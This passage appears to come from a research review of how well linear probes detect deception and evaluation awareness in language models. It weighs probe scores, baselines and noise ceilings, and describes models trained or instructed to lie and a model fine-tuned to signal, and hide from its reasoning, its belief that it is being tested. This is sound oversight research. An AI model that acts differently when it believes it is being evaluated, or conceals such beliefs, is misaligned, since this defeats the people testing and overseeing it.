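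Retraining the probe for each condition can also create false differences between conditions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals. Probes retrained for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one version, both probes were perfect on new ally trials, but on the same rival trials the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe 0.986. A fixed probe can also do worse than a retrained one. On a variant of the game, a fixed probe fell to 0.282 while a retrained probe reached 1.000.

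In that variant, the model had to infer the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. When the prompt states the bit, a probe may only be detecting a copy of it. The mixed-training probe for the inferred bit stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 at a later layer, so it wasn't just detecting a copy. But none of the models in this variant lied reliably, so the main result still depends on prompts that state the bit.

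The experiments also don't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Adding the mixed-training probe's direction to the reward-trained Gemma's activations made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Mixed training also requires labelled examples of deception, which researchers may not have if they haven't caught the model lying.

### Do some models fail to notice tests?

Many probes for a model's awareness of being tested have had low or middling scores, which makes this concept a good case for these methods. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built six such probes for Llama-3.3-70B, each from different training data, in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They tested the probes on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half from tests and half from ordinary use. The AUROCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.829 at the best layers. All six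 probes read the same model, so someone who tried only the weakest could have badly underestimated what the model represents.

They also measured floors, which are the scores that simple baselines reach. One probe was built from 203 pairs of opposite answers to questions such as whether the model knew it was in an evaluation. The probe scored 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. With the highest baseline, 0.598, as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, the probe's rescaled score is 0.54.

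Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same 203 pairs to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they took the layer whose AUROC was furthest from 0.5 in either direction. They concluded that awareness grows with model size, following a power law. They left out the Qwen models, which didn't follow the trend, citing earlier reports that these models had seen benchmark data during training.

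*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, and found no sign that any of them had memorized the SAD prompts. Qwen's best AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, and was 0.730 at 32 billion. Gemma 2's fell from 0.756 to 0.660 to 0.586 as the models grew. The highest score, 0.873, came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. A universal power law relating AUROC to model size therefore looks unlikely.

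Even a real rise in probe scores with model size wouldn't necessarily mean that awareness rises too. In Wu and Wei's experiments, probes on larger models needed far fewer labels to approach their limits. Since every model was probed with the same 203 pairs, some of the rise could come from a higher data ceiling for larger models.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 models with several methods. Its results and Manek's together show how much the score of one model, Gemma 2 9B, depends on the method.

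| Method | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from the 203 pairs (Manek) | SAD prompts | 0.660 |
| Probe from the 203 pairs (Nayan and colleagues) | SAD prompts | 0.707 |
| Probe from the 203 pairs | Prompts that vary format and purpose separately | 0.718 |
| Logistic regression trained on other SAD prompts | SAD prompts | 0.996 |
| The model's own judgment | Chat transcripts | 0.676 |
| The model's own judgment | Prompts that vary format and purpose separately | 0.508 |

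The score of 0.996 implies that the noise ceiling for these SAD prompts is close to 1, assuming that no near-copies leaked into the test data. Noisy labels therefore can't explain the scores of about 0.7. The probes trained on the 203 pairs had not found a direction that separates the SAD prompts well. But the 0.996 doesn't prove that the model is aware of tests, because the probe's training and test prompts come from the same dataset.

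Gemma 2 27B, which had the lowest score in Manek's study (0.586), is the strongest candidate for a model that lacks the concept, though Manek doesn't claim that it does. If its 46 layers were independent and had no signal, the best of them would still score that high on 400 prompts about 6% of the time. The model also performed at chance when it classified the SAD prompts itself, getting 50.7% right. But a simple 90% interval around 0.586 extends up to 0.63, so the result doesn't rule out 0.60 even before any correction. And when Nayan and colleagues asked the same model to classify chat transcripts, its AUROC was 0.693, one of the highest in their study. It may have relied on format, but it could clearly distinguish those tests from ordinary use.

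### Weak links that may be too noisy to interpret

Some of these studies also conclude that what models represent has little to do with what they say. The evidence is weaker than it looks. Heidari and colleagues compared each prompt's probe score with a judge model's rating of whether the response mentioned a test. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of all six models. However, 93.9% to 99.8% of the responses got a rating of zero. If a share q of the responses get a nonzero rating and these ratings are all equal, even a perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of only

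√[3q(1 − q)]

This ceiling is 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often and 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least. The highest observed correlation was 0.188, for Qwen3-32B, whose ceiling is 0.39. With that ceiling, a correlation of 0.188 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74 for predicting which responses would mention a test, which is not a weak link. But the best random direction reached 0.134 on the same model, an AUROC of about 0.67, so much of the 0.188 may come from picking the best layer. There are too few nonzero ratings to show whether a link exists.

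A probe's score also depends on which layer and tokens it uses. For Nemotron 49B, probes on most layers scored near chance at the last token, but probes on the middle layers separated tests from ordinary use when Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens.

Nayan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between models' probe scores and how well the models classified transcripts. They count this non-significant result as evidence that evaluation awareness is several separate things. But with about 35 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.2, so a modest correlation in either direction remains possible.

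### What a claim of absence would need

None of these five studies reports a noise ceiling for its probe scores. The closest figure is a human AUROC of 0.819, which Nayan and colleagues quote from earlier work on classifying transcripts. It isn't a ceiling for these probes, because it comes from a different task and a probe could score higher than a person.

A bigger problem is that the labels record where a prompt came from, while the claim is usually about whether the model recognized it as a test. Donnelly and colleagues made it possible to compare the two. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a family of models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training kept the model from discussing this in its reasoning. When a system prompt identified it as one of these models, the sign appeared in 99.7% of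 its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, 14.8% of its answers to ordinary user prompts, and only 5.0% of its answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. Adding to the system prompt that the conversation was an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, which suggests that the sign tracks the model's beliefs about being tested.

If the sign is accurate, these figures are the contamination rates of labels based on origin. For MMLU questions and ordinary prompts, a is 0.003 and b is 0.148, so a perfect detector of recognition would have an AUROC of 0.92 against these labels. For HarmBench, a is 0.95 and the same detector would score 0.45, so an auditor who saw only that score would conclude that the probe was useless.

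The model is also a positive control for recognition, and existing methods mostly fail to detect recognition in it. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten linear probes, 22 readouts that translate activations into words, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. They built all of these from the original model, without using the section sign, and none recovered it reliably. If the same methods find nothing in another model, that is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't recognize tests. A probe trained directly on the section sign might do better, but ordinary models don't provide such labels.

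A researcher who wants to claim that Gemma 2 27B lacks a linear representation of being tested needs labels for what the model recognized. Without them, the researcher would have to limit the claim to where prompts came from. To test this narrower claim, the researcher should use training data that varies format and purpose independently, choose the layer on separate data, measure how the score changes with more training examples, and check that the same pipeline detects a comparably subtle concept in the same model. The narrower claim would be reasonable if the 90% interval for the corrected score stayed between 0.40 and 0.60 for each format.
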